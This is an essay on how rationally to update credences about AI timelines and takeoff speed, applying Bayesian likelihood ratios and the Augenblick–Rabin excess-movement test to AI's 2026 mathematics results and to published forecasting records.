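The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that even a huge event should rarely change someone's views much if they had thought about it beforehand. Someone who had studied terrorism before 2001 might have expected an enormous attack about once every fifty years. When one came, they could have checked their estimate and kept the precautions they already thought right.

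Alexander gives the example of pandemics that begin in a laboratory. A person is undecided between two theories, one that puts the chance of such a pandemic in any decade at 33% and one that puts it at 10%. Learning that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would raise their confidence in the first theory from 50% to just over 75%, but their estimate of the chance of another such pandemic in the next decade would rise only from about 21% to 27.5%. Learning that it had not come from a laboratory would lower the estimate to about 20%. Alexander says that anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20%.

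A comment in the AlphaGo Zero discussion, apparently by Hanson, also used terrorism as an example. A big attack is evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every day without one is weak evidence that they are not, and the whole record may come to nothing. The same applies to powerful new tools in AI. If the chance of finding one in a given year is 30% on Yudkowsky's view and 20% on Hanson's, a discovery has a ratio of 1.5 and a year without one has a ratio of 0.875. One discovery in four years therefore has a combined ratio of

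1.5 × 0.875³ = 1.005

A person who updates only in the years with a discovery will drift steadily towards Yudkowsky.

Alexander allows several exceptions. An event can expose a flaw in the model behind a forecast, or it can be something a person thought almost impossible. Some things aren't matters of frequency, such as a spouse cheating at the first opportunity. One of his readers added that people who had never formed a view can reasonably learn a lot from a dramatic event.

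After the Riemann proof, anyone who had thought one was decades away has to make a large revision to their view of what AI can do. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for a solution about a month earlier. In 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

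Other people revised too much. Mowshowitz reports that the probability of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose on betting markets from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Moving from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. Someone whose 5% was sound could justify that move only with news they had given at most a 10% chance. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, but thought the probability should have been above 5% before it.

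### The mathematics of 2026

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By early December 2026, AI systems and people who relied heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The evidence that AI can do research mathematics at the highest level is overwhelming.

It also holds up well when selection is taken into account. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had posed to its model in October, so readers can compare the 372 results with some 3,600 failures. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs cover 90 of what AI models regard as the top 500 open problems in mathematics, so the successes weren't confined to obscure questions. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly refuting conjectures by finding a single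 counterexample. Leech and colleagues also estimate that a result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average, which counts against the idea that such results take vast amounts of computing power.

Yudkowsky was also addressing selection when he remarked that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In the comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Häggström quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". Naming a warning sign in advance guards against selection, but it doesn't supply a likelihood ratio. A canary's death warns miners because canaries seldom die in clean air. Similarly, one would need to know how often AI would prove the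 Riemann hypothesis on the way to a slow takeoff.

The results are far from independent. A single model produced all 372 of OpenAI's October results. Its proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results from the same release. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with one of OpenAI's October announcements. Giving each of the 372 results a likelihood ratio of 1.01 in favour of a fast takeoff, and multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent, would produce about 40 to 1. A sounder method is to treat the year's mathematics as one or two large improvements in AI models and ask how much evidence those improvements provide.

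AI's advances in mathematics were considerable evidence about timelines. Häggström argues that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and that the best systems may be able to start improving themselves within months. One objection is that a problem AI solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, accepted this but replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

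Soares's reply does bear on takeoff speed, since software could improve very quickly if much better algorithms were within easy reach. Suppose the chance that they are within easy reach is 60% if takeoff will be fast and 30% if it will be slow. Suppose also that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 had a 12% chance if they are within easy reach and an 8% chance if they are not. The proof then had a 10.4% chance if takeoff will be fast and a 9.2% chance if it will be slow. The ratio of 1.13 raises a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to 22%. A larger update would require a closer link between the difficulty of mathematics and the difficulty of improving AI.

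The pace of the improvement may be better evidence than any single theorem. In July 2025 AI matched the best school students at the Olympiad, and sixteen months later it proved the Riemann hypothesis. At least in mathematics, AI did not stay near the level of human experts for long. If progress this quick had a 45% chance given a fast takeoff and a 30% chance given a slow one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to 27%. This evidence overlaps with Soares's argument, so the two ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied.

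There are good reasons not to go much above 1.5. A computer can check success in mathematics, as it can in Go, but in only some of AI research. The models also drew heavily on what people already knew. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer was stunned by the solutions and called them deeply creative. But they relied on human knowledge far more than AlphaGo Zero did, and they fit Hanson's view of how AI improves at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

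The October results have also had little practical effect so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications, but thought that anyone who harped on this misunderstood how mathematics comes to benefit science and technology. He expected some practical uses once mathematicians had absorbed the ideas. An early lack of applications is therefore likely whether takeoff is fast or slow, so it can't be strong evidence against a fast one.

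A sceptic might still give the whole year in mathematics a ratio of 1 for takeoff speed, arguing that progress on checkable problems is not evidence about the rest of research. If so, a fast takeoff would be no less likely had AI stayed at the level of school competitions throughout 2026. On the figures above, such a stall would have lowered a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to about 16%.

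## Checking a history of updates for bias

A person can have a reasonable explanation for every update and still be biased in the same direction each time. The bias may be visible only in the whole record. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for such records that doesn't require judging the evidence behind each update.

Take a series of credences in one claim. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes from each credence to the next. The uncertainty at a credence p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q,

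(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

The left side is the excess movement, which is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The person already knows p, and the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right side, and therefore of the excess movement, is zero.

Suppose someone's credence in a fast takeoff goes from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. The movement is 0.1² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.055. Uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25 over the three updates, a reduction of −0.16, so the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is 0.055 − (−0.16) = 0.215.

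That looks bad, but a perfect reasoner could easily produce the same series. Imagine someone who expects up to three warning signs in turn, and whose credence drops to zero as soon as one fails to appear:

| Credences | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.090 | −0.080 |
| 10%, 20%, 0% | 21.4% | 0.050 | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| 10%, 20%, 35%, 0% | 8.6% | 0.155 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
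| 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% | 20% | 0.055 | −0.160 | 0.215 |

The excesses average zero when weighted by their probabilities. One in five such people will reach 50%, and anyone who looks only at that group will see suspicious records.

### How many series it takes

In a working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate that if a single series starts at 10% and continues until the truth is known, its movement must exceed 1.64 before one can reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence. The series above would reach only 0.305 even if a fast takeoff began the next day. To reach 1.64, the person would have to swing between 10% and 50% eleven times.

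A single series of updates can't show that an observer's credence moved too little. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and will win if he does and lose otherwise. An observer's credence in his victory rises slightly with each quiet day. If he wins, the squared changes add up to almost zero while uncertainty has fallen by 0.25, even though the observer made no mistake.

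With many series, one can average the excess over all the steps and run an ordinary statistical test of whether the mean is zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 55 series like the one from 10% to 50%. They simulated forecasters who overreacted moderately to each signal, and the test detected the bias 10% of the time with ten series and 62% with a hundred.

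In the forecasts of 3,408 volunteers, who predicted 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. This excess was partly a personal habit, since people with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71. The predictions of a baseball website's algorithm for picking winners moved about 7% too little, while prices on a sports betting market moved about 5% too much.

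Careless reporting can also produce excess movement. If a person's stated credence varies randomly around their real one with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each step adds 0.005 to the expected excess. To explain the volunteers' 20% excess, the error would have to be about 13 points at a credence of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is a weak signal about takeoff speed, so someone who follows it daily has reason to suspect that they update too much.

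### Biases the test misses

Suppose the person at 50% then moves to 65%, 80% and 90%. The excess over these three steps is −0.105, although the drift is as steady as before. The factor (2p − 1) changes sign at 50%, so a drift towards 50% shows up in the test as too much movement and a drift away from it as too little. Someone who counts every advance as evidence for a fast takeoff could go from 10% to 90% with an excess of only 0.11.

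Augenblick and Rabin expect a simpler test to work better for this kind of bias, which is to check whether the changes average zero. The checker has to decide in advance which direction to suspect, but this is easy for takeoff speed, where believers in a fast takeoff may drift towards fast and sceptics towards slow. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies these methods to AI agents, uses another simple check, which is whether high credences tend to rise further (a sign of entrenchment) or fall back (a sign of overreaction).

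A sceptic who ignores all news and stays at 1% for ten years still passes the Augenblick–Rabin test, because the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. The test also fails to detect a bad starting credence. In the simulations, forecasters who began at 60% instead of the correct 50% were hardly more likely to fail it than perfect reasoners. The plainer test detected the error about half the time with a hundred series.

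### Median dates and passing time

Most published forecasts of AI are median dates, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an event will have happened. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't have to hold for median dates. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to human-level AI arriving in 2030 and 40% to 2060, and will learn next month which it is. Their median is 2030, with a 40% chance of moving to 2060, so they should expect it to move 12 years later on average. Their mean date, 2042, has no expected change. But few people forecast mean dates, because any chance that the event never happens makes the mean infinite.

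Medians also move later just because time passes. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 on, if it hasn't arrived already, has a median of 2032. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, their median becomes 2033, and if it hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, their median becomes 2037, even though their view of AI hasn't changed. They could have predicted the first delay with 90% confidence.

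The remedy is to record a credence that the event will happen by a fixed date. The same person starts with a 65.1% credence in human-level AI by the end of 2035. A year without it lowers that to 61.3%, while its arrival would raise it to 100%, and

0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1%

A further problem with a crowd's median is that it can move when people join or leave. If 60 people forecast 2050 and 40 forecast 2035, the median is 2050. If 50 newcomers then forecast 2035, the median moves to 2035 without anyone having changed their mind.

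The forecasting site Metaculus has both problems. In July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, its forecast for a general AI with robotic skills was October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. In early 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus listing gave August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Passing time can't explain the 25-year move, because it pushes forecasts later, but newcomers might explain some of it. The later ten-month delay is even less informative. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of arrival would have moved their date about two and a half years later over that period, so the news may have made early arrival seem slightly more likely to the crowd. Measuring how much people changed their minds would require the forecasts of those who took part throughout.

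### The AI Futures Project's record

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has an unusually full record of forecasts by two named people. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions, and the April 2026 figures apply a shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

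| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two changes in 2024 that the table leaves out. If each move had been equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. That is weak evidence of bias, especially since people are more likely to examine a record that has caught their attention.

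The runs of updates in the same direction also ended. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later, while a forecaster who assumed the same chance every year would have moved it one year later. Kokotajlo attributed the change to an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and said that events such as the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions. In early 2026, coding agents improved faster than the two had expected, and both medians moved earlier again. This is roughly what one would hope to see from people who count stalls as well as advances, though these forecasts concern timelines rather than takeoff speed.

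Very little of this record can be used in the Augenblick–Rabin test. Kokotajlo gave human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, an excess of 0.04. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, which is a different event with a different deadline. The question changed again in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Newspapers added to the confusion by comparing the year the group had once thought most likely, 2027, with its later medians.

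The most striking revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, but now all of the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

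An observation with a probability below 4% can justify a very large update, so the size of the update isn't suspicious. It matters more whether the 4% was reasonable. Events that a forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, and a single example can't show whether they happen more often. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in their model as well as in the world, but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied on METR's uncertain measurement, and someone who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should suspect that the true figure is lower.

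### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's records compare forecasts with outcomes. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers so far. These are the probabilities each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

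| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Math Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four questions depended on better language models, so it makes more sense to count them as one or two surprises, each with a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts. Treating the four as independent would give a ratio of about 65 to 1. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in cheap hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

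The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids the problem of a changing crowd by comparing the answers that the same 264 people gave in mid-2025 and nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The 264 series are not independent, because everyone had seen the same nine months of news. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in their data by grouping forecasts of the same event.

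In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated AI progress, experts had underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd, who had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September.

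The errors weren't all in the same direction. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The survey's respondents already expected human-level AI fairly soon.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

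These records all cover capabilities, dates or effects, and hardly anyone has published a regular series of credences in a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project says that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as timelines but gets far less attention. Among the panels, the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to doing so. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions about whether AI-driven research will lead to an explosion in capabilities.

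The AI Futures Project has revised its takeoff forecasts in both directions. Minor changes in April 2026 made Kokotajlo's forecast slightly faster. The August changes made takeoff somewhat slower because the model had left out the time needed to train new systems with better algorithms. Lifland's own forecast was faster than the model's because the model ignored the automation of chip design and production. The revisions came mostly from rethinking the model, so we can learn little from them about how the group responds to events.

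In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) roughly link events to takeoff speed. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February they found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which that year of progress would take about a year and a half. By August their estimate was 70–90%. But slower progress before coding is automated doesn't necessarily mean proportionally slower progress afterwards, since the feedback loop has hardly begun.

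### When every revision goes the same way

A run of revisions in one direction may come from bias. Someone who updates only half as much as each piece of news warrants will have to catch up later, so each revision helps predict the next. Honest surprise can also produce such a run. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the older trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts were too low. If progress had slowed, they would all have been too high. His misses therefore came largely from one surprise, although he also admits to an ordinary error about how steady progress translates into benchmark scores.

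The third possibility is that the person was right and the evidence gradually showed it. This can explain many of the moves towards earlier dates for particular achievements, because those achievements did come early. We can't yet use it to defend a steady rise or fall in someone's credence in a fast takeoff, because nobody knows whether takeoff will be fast.

One way to separate these explanations is to look at what a person did when the news they expected didn't come. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a forecaster who had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When that progress didn't happen, the forecaster lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028. Someone who counted everything in favour of early arrival would be unlikely to make several such reductions.

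Better data would come from asking the same people every few months for their credence that AI will go from human-level to vastly superhuman within a year. They would also say in advance, as Christiano did for the Olympiad, how they would update on the answers to questions due to be settled soon, such as whether research at Anthropic keeps speeding up. If their later credences were consistently higher than they had promised, they would be overreacting to signs of a fast takeoff or finding new reasons to believe in one. If they kept their promises but outcomes they had called unlikely kept happening, the problem would be their forecasts of events rather than their updating. If they kept their promises and the outcomes came about as often as predicted, a run of updates in one direction would not be a sign of bias.

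Adding more questions to such a panel would help more than adding more people, since everyone would be reacting to the same events. Some questions should be ones where believers in a fast takeoff expect nothing to happen. Even then, collecting enough independent answers to detect a moderate bias would take years.
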